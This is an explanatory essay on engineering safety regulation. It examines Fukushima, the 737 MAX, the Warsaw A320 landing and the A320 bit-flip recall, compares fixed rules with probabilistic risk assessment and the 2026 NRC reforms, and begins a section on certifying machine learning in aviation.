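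The builders of Fukushima Daiichi designed it in the 1960s to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the one that a Chilean earthquake had sent to that coast in 1960. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. That year, a Japanese government committee concluded that an earthquake capable of causing a great tsunami could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench, and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the plant and calculated a flood of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast, asked a society of civil engineers to study it and left the defences as they were. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit the plant.

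Experts disagreed about the forecast, and Japanese courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence partly because the judges did not consider it reliable enough. But the forecast's 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year, so even a manager who gave it only a one in ten chance of being right would have put the risk of such a flood at one in 5,000 a year. That is twice the rate that the older goal allows for core damage from all causes. Watertight doors and a few generators up the hill would have cost far less than a sea wall.

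The rule that a plant must withstand its design-basis flood therefore did not help, because the plant met the rule but the flood height had been set too low. A risk calculation that took the disputed forecast seriously would have protected the plant better than the fixed limit did, if somebody had acted on it.

### The 737 MAX: a hazard in the wrong class

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. These engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aeroplane had a sensor on each side to measure the angle, but MCAS used the reading from only one. It could also repeat its command every time the pilots corrected it. In its later review of the aeroplane, the FAA (2022) listed the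 reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that MCAS, an automatic flight control function, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few commands, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew apparently followed the right procedure by switching off the motor that moves the tail, but they still had to pull hard on the controls to hold the nose up. The data suggest that they had switched the motor back on by about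 half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It classed this hazard as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the limit was about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The class depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond:

- they would readily notice the tail moving, the nose dropping or the controls getting heavier;
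- they could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls;
- if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer on the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid all these warnings. According to the NTSB, neither crew immediately carried out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

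A third crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight. They switched off the tail motor and then switched it back on. When the problem returned, they switched it off for good and flew to their destination by hand. The other two crews crashed. Suppose the sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. Crashes would then stay within one in a billion hours only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to cope. A simulator test with a handful of pilots could not show that crews are that reliable.

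Boeing also expanded MCAS during development. It first intended the system for faster flight, then extended it to lower speeds in March 2016. Boeing's pilots tried the new version in the simulator and kept the same hazard class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators that reviewed the approval, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents it submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The FAA had left many of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also heard reports of undue pressure on those employees.

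Boeing seems to have misapplied the single-failure rule rather than broken it, though that depends on what counts as compliance. In those years, the general rule did not contain the ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe, but the FAA's guidance and its rule on flight controls did. A single faulty sensor contributed to each of two catastrophes, so the aeroplane lacked the protection the ban is meant to provide. It complied on paper because the ban applies only to catastrophic conditions. Once Boeing had classified the hazard as major, nobody had to show that a single failure could not cause it.

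This is a more serious weakness than an ordinary breach. Engineers apply the ban only to hazards they have already put in the worst class, so it is not the invariant it appears to be. In this case they chose the class by watching how pilots performed in a test, so a rule meant to avoid relying on behavioural assurance depended on it. The NTSB noted that manufacturers were still using the same process to certify other aircraft.

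Boeing fixed the problem with a simple change to the software. The new version compares the aeroplane's two sensors, both of which had been there from the start, and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle gets too steep.

### Warsaw: logic that worked as specified

Unlike MCAS, which acted on a false reading, the computers in the Warsaw accident of 14 September 1993 received correct sensor readings and followed their specification. Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, was landing in heavy rain. After touchdown, an airliner slows down using its wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the A320's computers blocked them until sensors indicated that the aeroplane was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy only if each main landing-gear leg carried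 a load of at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, while the reversers could deploy only if the load condition was met.

The crew had heard a warning of changing winds, so they flew faster than usual and banked slightly to the right to allow for a crosswind, but the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The aeroplane touched down on its right leg, too fast and well along the runway, and its wheels slid over the water on the surface without spinning up properly. The left leg took its load nine seconds later, after the aeroplane had travelled another 750 metres down the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers then came on, but the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aeroplane ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died.

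Polish investigators chiefly blamed the crew's decisions, and a slower landing nearer the start of the runway would probably have ended safely. But the program's logic used up distance that might have saved the aeroplane. The program met its requirements, so testing it more thoroughly against them would not have exposed the problem. To determine whether the aeroplane was on the ground, the designers used the load on both legs and the speed of the wheels, which nearly always give the right answer, but not in a banked landing on a flooded runway.

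Airbus later offered a lower load threshold of about two tonnes. This releases the spoilers and reversers sooner on a wet runway, but makes it easier for a light bounce to count as a landing. The designers had to choose between two dangers, and the Lauda Air crash shows they had good reason to fear deployment in the air more.

### The A320 recall: a protection lost in an update

A constraint may hold for years and then fail because of a seemingly unrelated change. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped and the plane lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text republished by NTSB Reports (2025), and the crew diverted to Tampa.

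Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aeroplane. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. A fast particle striking a memory chip can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a *single-event upset* or bit flip. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines, traced the weakness to one software version, L104, on one type of ELAC. In the worst case, the computer might move the elevators violently enough to overload the aeroplane's structure. Earlier versions did not have the weakness.

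About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only to go back to the previous version, L103+, which took about three hours. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that some older aircraft needed different hardware. Regulators required the change before the next flight. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aeroplanes, of which about 550 might need the work, and estimated the labour at $255 each. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still waiting.

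The cause remains uncertain. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, notes that no burst of solar particles was under way that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause than the Sun. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, by the French accident investigation bureau BEA, says that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite this to dispute the radiation theory and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault during such switches, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be right, since a bit flip might have triggered the switch. The NTSB had called the software's design only a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open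 in May 2026.

Bit flips were a known problem, and designers have to assume that they will happen and keep them from doing harm. A University of Surrey estimate, quoted by SIDC, suggests that the rate at flying altitude may have reached 60 errors an hour per gigabyte of memory during a solar storm on 11 and 12 November 2025, two weeks before the recall. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about every 17 hours.

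Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how aircraft computers are usually protected from particles that corrupt their data. The main protection is redundancy, since a particle will corrupt only one of three channels and the other two outvote it. Programmers can also add protection within each channel. Daniels helped to write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which stored every critical value three times, once with all its 0s and 1s reversed. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the others. Memory that corrects its own errors also helps, but it does not protect data inside the processor.

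European and American regulators had published guidance on bit flips years before the update. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function whose results the other channels did not check, and that its programmers had not stored the critical data in triplicate, but says this is a guess. If this is right, the redundant channels still worked for everything they had originally protected, but the new function bypassed them. Airbus's alert lists the new version as part of a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so the update was apparently meant to make the aeroplane safer.

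Old approvals can weaken in a similar way. Under the rules for modified aircraft, Boeing did not have to reassess parts of the 737 that its changes did not affect, and some requirements for the MAX dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this process handled separate changes well but their combined effects poorly.

### What the accidents prove

Defenders of hard constraints can point out that every repair was another constraint. Nuclear plant owners can place emergency power so that no flood can reach all of it, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, and an A320 computer can check critical data against a second copy. On this view, the accidents show that constraints were missing or misapplied, and the remedy is to write better ones.

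That argument is convincing only if people could have written the condition before the accident, because afterwards somebody can always write one that would have prevented it. In three of these cases they could have. TEPCO had calculated the height of the flood, the FAA's guidance already told manufacturers to design for single failures, and regulators had published advice on bit flips. Warsaw is less clear, since a designer would have had to imagine a banked landing, a tailwind and standing water at once.

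The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents whatever anyone does. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand, and events follow one another so fast that there is little time to step in. Small failures that are harmless separately will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds more parts and interactions. Perrow thought nuclear power had both features and that society should give it up.

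Part of Perrow's theory fits the evidence well. The Warsaw interlock was there to prevent an accident, Boeing added MCAS to improve the aeroplane's handling near a stall, and the A320 update belonged to a safety programme. In all three, something added to make flying safer helped to cause the harm. Fukushima fits much less well, because the generators stopped when their basement flooded, which can be explained without a theory of complex interactions. Airliners are also a problem for the theory, because Perrow put them among the complex, fast-moving systems, yet they now very rarely crash. Perrow claimed that such accidents are inevitable but gave no rate, so a very low rate doesn't refute the claim. Without a rate, though, the claim gives a regulator little help in deciding whether a particular design is safe enough.

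Leveson's criticism is more useful, and closer to the defenders' position than it first appears. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that many accidents happen without any component failing, so an analysis that only asks how each part might break will miss them. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a computer, a pilot or a regulator, gives commands based on its model of the system, which feedback keeps up to date. Analysts look for cases where giving a command at the wrong time, giving it for too long or not giving it at all would be dangerous. At Warsaw, the computers' model wrongly had the aeroplane still flying, so they released the spoilers too late. MCAS also had a wrong model, and gave a command when none was needed.

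Leveson still wants constraints. The theory defines safety as enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves, including its managers and its regulator, and rejects the idea that a list of conditions on equipment is enough. A checklist of failed parts would have missed the problems at both TEPCO and Boeing. TEPCO's engineers had the right number, but its managers did not act on it. Boeing's assessments lagged behind its design, and the FAA did not know enough to notice.

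These cases show that people seldom recheck the assumptions behind a constraint unless checking them is somebody's job, and that much depends on what happens after the first warning. Airbus and the regulators issued a worldwide recall 29 days after an aircraft dropped 100 feet, without being sure of the cause. After the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX kept flying with the original MCAS for 19 weeks, until the crash in Ethiopia. None of these cases shows that invariants fail often, since accident reports seldom record the ones that held. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, had been masking a dangerous fault before anyone knew of it.

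## Replacing fixed rules with calculated risk

A risk calculation could have shown before the tsunami that Fukushima Daiichi's flood limit was too low. Many nuclear engineers think such calculations should replace much of the rulebook. In *risk-informed regulation*, regulators use calculated risk to help decide which requirements apply, but weigh it alongside considerations such as defence in depth and safety margins.

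The first argument for replacing fixed rules with calculated risk is that fixed rules waste effort. A plant owner must obey every rule, however little it adds to safety, and engineers who spend time on barely conceivable accidents have less time for likely ones. The builders of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, needed nearly 200 licence amendments during construction. The NRC concedes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rules proposed in July 2026, that some changes needed its approval although they hardly affected safety, such as edits to a bibliography.

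People write fixed rules with a particular machine in mind. Most American reactor rules were written for water-cooled reactors, so a company that wants to use helium or molten salt as a coolant may have to request exemptions from rules about accidents its design cannot have. Even after checking a plant against every rule, an inspector doesn't know how often to expect a meltdown.

Delaying a reactor can also cause deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor makes about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if a rule holds one up for a year and coal supplies the electricity instead, about 200 people die at that rate. The toll is much lower if the replacement is gas or a modern coal plant with good filters. A rule about pipe breaks doesn't account for any of these deaths.

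### How analysts build a risk assessment

Analysts begin a probabilistic risk assessment by listing *initiating events*, the faults and outside hazards that could start an accident, and estimating how often each one happens. Suppose a small leak opens in a reactor's cooling circuit once in 200 years. Pumps must then inject water from a tank. When the tank runs low, operators must switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment.

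Analysts estimate how often the injection fails by drawing a fault tree, as engineers do for airliners. In this plant, no water reaches the core if both pumps break down (6 times in 10,000, allowing for causes they share), if the pumps have no electricity (4 in 10,000) or if the operators switch them off by mistake (20 in 10,000). Any one of these failures is enough, so the analysts add the chances and get 30 in 10,000.

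An *event tree* then works forward from the leak and branches wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail. Multiplying the leak's frequency by the probabilities along each path gives the frequency of each outcome.

| What happens after a small leak | Chance | Frequency of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Injection works and the operators switch over in time | 99.5% | None |
| Injection works but the operators fail to switch over | 0.2% | 1 in 100,000 years |
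| Injection fails | 0.3% | 1 in 67,000 years |

Small leaks therefore damage the core once in 40,000 years. Suppose the largest pipe breaks once in 20,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails in one out of 100 such breaks, because it has to deliver far more water at once. Large breaks then damage the core once in 2 million years, 50 times less often than small leaks.

The owner can use these figures to decide what to fix. Making large breaks impossible would prevent one core-damage accident every 2 million years. Halving how often operators wrongly switch off the pumps would prevent one every 200,000 years, ten times as many, and might require only a better gauge and some training.

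A real assessment covers thousands of parts and many initiating events. American plant owners usually calculate the total frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. Estimating deaths requires a further stage that models the weather, the population and the evacuation.

### Small leaks and large pipes

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 reached similar conclusions about two real plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work for the American government. His team found that small leaks, other disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than a sudden break of the largest pipe, the accident on which the rules of the time centred.

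They also found a weakness at Surry that had attracted little attention. Two valves in a row kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of a low-pressure pipe that led outside the containment. If both failed, the pipe could burst and the core could melt with an open path to the outside. Testing the valves regularly would make such an accident much less likely.

Rasmussen's study estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human mistakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the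 executive summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing water, in effect through a small leak. An indicator light led the operators to think that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators took a gauge reading to mean that the circuit already held too much water, so they cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and only a little radioactive material escaped.

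Supporters of risk assessment have cited the accident ever since, because it combined two things that Rasmussen's team had emphasised. The presidential commission that investigated it also criticised the industry's preoccupation with large breaks. But one accident can't confirm a calculated frequency, and nobody needed a calculation to foresee this one, because a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators there had also cut the flow of water, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

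The accident is also an argument for the old rules. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the containment and raised the pressure to about half of what the building was designed to withstand. The building was that strong because its designers had to assume a break in the largest pipe. That accident was unlikely, but designing for it also protected the plant against a hydrogen burn that the designers had not planned for.

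Risk assessment has sometimes led to more rules. In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule on disturbances in which the control rods fail to drop, and in 1988 it adopted one on station blackouts, which fall outside the single-failure criterion. The NRC now cites both as cases where studies of risk and operating experience revealed dangers the original design basis had left out.

### How safe is safe enough

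In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which compare the risk from a reactor with risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits were about one in 2 million a year for prompt death and one in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

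Calculating deaths is difficult, so the NRC uses simpler stand-ins for water-cooled reactors: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release no more than once in 100,000. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) traces how the agency derived its figures. By a rough calculation, a plant that has a large early release once in 100,000 years meets the goal for prompt deaths as long as the release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of dying.

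The goals have no direct legal force, because the law requires adequate protection and the NRC has never equated that with a number. They also cover only deaths near the plant. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi drove more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so a plant that had such an accident every 10,000 years might well meet both goals. Lyman (2022), in *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, calls the health goals "crude and archaic" because they overlook the greater harm radiation does to disadvantaged groups. Lyman directs nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group.

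British law requires an owner to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, and sets no single figure for "safe enough". The owner must make every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

Suppose an accident would kill 100 people and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A modification that halves this chance would save 0.02 lives on average over 40 years. If the owner values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the owner must make the change unless it costs over £400,000. Counting the cost of evacuation and lost land would raise that threshold considerably. This duty applies even to a plant that meets its numerical limits, although ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements once the risk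 is very small.

American rules similarly require owners to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to eliminate that principle after 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Without it, owners would have no duty to reduce doses that were already within the limits.

### The American reforms of 2026

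Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, instructed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. It called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" wherever feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". It also called for strict limits on the NRC's power to demand design changes once construction has begun.

The first large reform of 2026 began before the order. The NRC proposed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type, in October 2024 and published the final version on 30 March 2026. The rules took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is voluntary, and companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52. Applicants who choose it use a risk analysis to work out which safety functions the reactor needs and what the equipment must achieve, instead of starting from criteria written for water-cooled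 plants. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* guides applicants through the same first steps as the worked example, from initiating events to the sequences that follow.

The NRC announced its larger proposal on 1 July 2026 (docket NRC-2025-0975). The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to the NRC (2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) counts 17 main provisions in over 550 pages, among them licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20. These are the provisions that bear most directly on fixed rules:

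| Subject | Present practice | Proposal | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accidents to design for | A standard list, drawn up for large water-cooled reactors | Sort events mainly by how often they start | Separate rules on particular accidents, such as station blackout |
| Numerical limits on temperature, pressure and so on | Meet the limit or obtain an exemption | Propose a different criterion based on risk or performance | The NRC must still find adequate protection |
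| General design criteria | Obtain an exemption to depart from one | Justify the departure in the application | The NRC reviews the justification as before |
| Control-rod accidents | Analyse a rod being ejected or dropped | Propose another accident that suits the design | The design must still withstand some accident of this kind |
| Changes an owner makes without asking the NRC | Judge the effect on risk by engineering methods | Calculate the effect on core damage and large early releases | Defence in depth and safety margins |

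The thresholds would divide accidents into design-basis events, which owners must analyse with pessimistic assumptions, and *beyond-design-basis events*, for which they may use more realistic ones. Owners could leave some rare events out of their analysis entirely if no other rule covered them. The thresholds are in draft guidance, so applicants could argue for different ones without an exemption. If the threshold were once in 10,000 years, the small leak in the worked example would stay in the design basis. The large pipe break would fall outside it, but the separate rule on emergency cooling would still require the owner to analyse it.

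Sorting events by how often they start is simpler than calculating risk, but it can give events the wrong priority. An event that starts once in 50,000 years and always melts the core causes almost as much core damage as all the small leaks in the example, which start 250 times as often. The NRC chose this approach because sorting by complete accident sequences would usually need a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require. The draft guidance adds qualitative criteria that may catch rare but severe events.

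Designers would still have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel and show that the plant would limit the radiation dose outside it. They may rely only on equipment built to the highest safety standard, and must make pessimistic assumptions about the rest. This requirement resembles the fourth level of defence in depth, because it applies however unlikely the release is. The NRC would reword it to allow *functional containment*, in which several barriers, such as coatings around each grain of fuel, together hold in radioactive material as a containment building would.

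The change goes further for population density around a site. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas, but would allow a reactor in a denser one if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified the risk.

At least one provision would tighten the rules. Under the current process for certain standard designs, an owner could, in the worst case, permanently remove some equipment meant for severe accidents without asking the NRC. The proposal would extend the check on such changes to all severe accidents.

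The NRC has since finalised part of the wider rewrite. A rule finalised on 22 October lets applicants for commercial licences use test data and analyses from reactors built under the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the July package was still a proposal a month before the order's deadline. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC also announced a final rule limiting the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, to novel and safety-significant questions.

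### What the savings would have to cover

The NRC estimates that the July package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. Suppose a large release costs $200 billion, roughly what the Japanese government estimated for Fukushima in 2016. The 94 American reactors would run for 3,760 reactor-years over the next 40 years. If the package raised the frequency of such accidents by one in 400,000 reactor-years, the expected cost of the added accidents would cancel the undiscounted savings.

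That is a small margin for error, and no risk assessment can reliably detect a change that small across a whole fleet. The comparison does understate the proposal's benefits, because the savings leave out the value of extra electricity and of cleaner air if new reactors replace coal. If the reforms led the industry to build even a few large reactors it would otherwise abandon, those benefits could easily exceed the savings on paperwork. It is uncertain whether the reforms would do this, since high construction costs and interest rates also stop reactors from being built.

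Davin and Phalen's *Comments of the National Association of Manufacturers on NRC’s Rulemaking* (2026) supports the package partly for this reason. It argues that current rules tie up projects in red tape that "favors conservatism over innovation".

### How far to trust the numbers

The least reliable figure in the worked example is the chance that operators will switch off the pumps by mistake. If it is one in 50 instead of one in 500, small leaks damage the core once in 8,700 years instead of once in 40,000, and the plant no longer meets the older goal of once in 10,000 years. Analysts can measure how often pumps fail to start, but the chance of a human mistake depends on the situation. At Three Mile Island, the gauge reading made the mistake more likely, so a figure based on how operators behave with good information would have been far too low.

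A risk assessment also leaves out whatever the analysts did not think of. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its study, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. A fault tree omits this kind of common-cause failure unless someone has traced where the cables run.

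Supporters of calculated risk reply that fixed rules are just as incomplete. A design basis contains only the accidents that its designers imagined, and at Fukushima they imagined too small a flood. An analyst who learns of a new danger can add it to the model and see at once how much it matters, whereas changing a rule can take years. This reply is fair for accidents on a list but weaker against physical margins, because a strong building or a second pump can help in accidents that nobody listed, as the containment at Three Mile Island did.

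Owners may also be tempted to adjust uncertain figures until the plant passes. AECL's unexplained estimate of $10^{-11}$ for a computer error in the Therac-25 shows that a low estimate can be a poor guide to the actual risk. Under the July proposal, an owner could change the plant without prior NRC review if its own calculation showed that the change hardly raised the risk. Many small changes could add up. If each raised the core-damage frequency by one in a million a year, 25 of them would double the frequency from small leaks in the example.

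The NRC has tried to limit this. It must already have accepted the owner's risk model for an earlier use, the model must cover the change in question, and the change must preserve defence in depth and safety margins. A separate provision would let owners adopt new methods of safety analysis without approval for each one, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking new methods. These conditions make it difficult to fabricate figures, but they are less effective against estimates that are honest but too optimistic, since an accepted model can still contain an operator error rate that is ten times too low.

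The best argument for calculated risk is that fixed rules also depend on probabilities, but leave them unstated. Designers must assume that the largest pipe breaks but not that the reactor vessel does, because regulators judged the vessel far less likely to fail. The single-failure criterion requires a plant to survive one broken pump but not two. That makes sense only if two independent failures are rare enough to neglect, which depends on how reliable the pumps are. Writing these judgements down lets regulators check them against experience and find errors they might otherwise never notice.

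Regulators cannot avoid judging probabilities, but some judgements need more precision than others. A regulator can require a second pump if it believes only that pumps sometimes fail, but before letting an owner remove one, it needs to know that the remaining risk is tiny, which testing and experience can seldom establish. If a risk assessment wrongly leads an owner to add a safeguard, the owner wastes money, but if it wrongly leads the owner to remove one, the mistake may come to light only in an accident.

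Risk assessment is therefore most convincing when analysts use it to compare hazards and find weak points, as Rasmussen's team did with the valves at Surry. Much of the July proposal would instead use it to relax requirements. That can still be right where a rule does almost nothing for safety, or where the protection it requires is expensive and the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. In the second case, someone has to make sure that the owner spends the savings on preventing that harm.

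### Objections to the proposals themselves

Some critics object more to how the NRC is changing the rules than to the calculations. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of eleven states ask the NRC to withdraw the July package. They complain that the public had only 45 days to comment, while three related proposals were open at the same time, and that the NRC refused every request for an extension. The NRC had allowed 120 days for Part 53. The attorneys general also argue that a narrower definition of "construction" would let companies build large parts of a plant before any public review. Illinois, which has 11 reactors, supports modernisation in general but wants independent inspection and verification to continue.

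Tim Judson of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group opposed to nuclear power, raised a different objection to the rule on government reactors. In a statement issued by Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), he argues that a military approval cannot replace a civilian review, because the armed forces expose their own personnel to dangers from which the law protects civilians. The final rule partly addresses this objection, since applicants must still show that they comply with the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

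The disagreement over fixed rules is sharpest over functional containment. The NRC has given Long Mott Energy a permit to build four small helium-cooled reactors beside a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. Instead of a conventional containment building, they will rely on tough ceramic coatings around the fuel grains, which should hold in the radioactive material at temperatures that would destroy the metal tubes around ordinary fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* treats the permit as a sign of a broken regulator. A conventional containment would add a great deal of cost and little safety if the coatings perform as the designers expect, but it would offer protection that did not depend on the fuel if a manufacturing fault weakened many grains at once. Tests on samples can show that the coatings are usually sound, but it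 is harder to rule out a defect shared across a batch.

Even some supporters of reform want more safeguards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear energy, expects many of the new rules to make licensing more efficient. But its president, Judi Greenwald, asks the NRC in *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. This openness matters more when calculations replace fixed limits. Anyone can check whether a plant has two pumps, but checking a calculated risk of one in a million takes a specialist with access to the model. The NRC is also giving its own independent experts fewer cases to review.

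## How the three sectors regulate machine learning

A risk assessment needs a failure rate for every part, and a fixed rule needs a design that an inspector can check. Machine learning makes both hard to supply. In *supervised learning*, the kind that regulators mostly consider, engineers give a program thousands of pictures in which somebody has marked the runway, instead of writing instructions for recognising one. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the marks. A large network has millions of weights. The engineers then freeze the weights and measure how often the program is wrong on pictures not used in training.

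### Why learned software does not fit the rules

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aircraft and avionics companies, lists where the usual software standard doesn't work for machine learning. Reviewers of conventional software can trace a requirement, such as sounding an alarm below 500 feet, to the lines of code that implement it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The standard's rules on test coverage also stop being useful. A program that deploys thrust reversers needs three tests to show that each of its two conditions affects the result, but every neuron in a network is involved in processing every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

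In machine learning, the training data take the place of the specification, and gaps in them are hard to notice. If no training image shows a runway under snow, the engineers have never told the program what to do there, and reviewing the code will not reveal the omission. The National Academies describe a standard for cars, ISO 21448, that covers hazards in which everything works as intended but the system meets a situation it cannot handle. The Warsaw landing was such a case, although people had written that program by hand.

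If a network misreads one runway picture in 1,000 and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, it will make about 108 mistakes an hour. If every mistake were catastrophic, the limit of one in a billion per hour would allow only one mistake in about $10^{14}$ pictures. This calculation overstates the problem, because a better picture usually follows a thirtieth of a second later and ordinary software can average over several pictures. But averaging helps only when mistakes are isolated, and ten seconds of glare could spoil 300 pictures in a row.

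### Aviation: a cap on how much harm a failure may do

EASA divides AI into three kinds of use: assistance to a human, teamwork with a human, and advanced automation. It wrote its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover the first two kinds of use and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, the second of which will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September.

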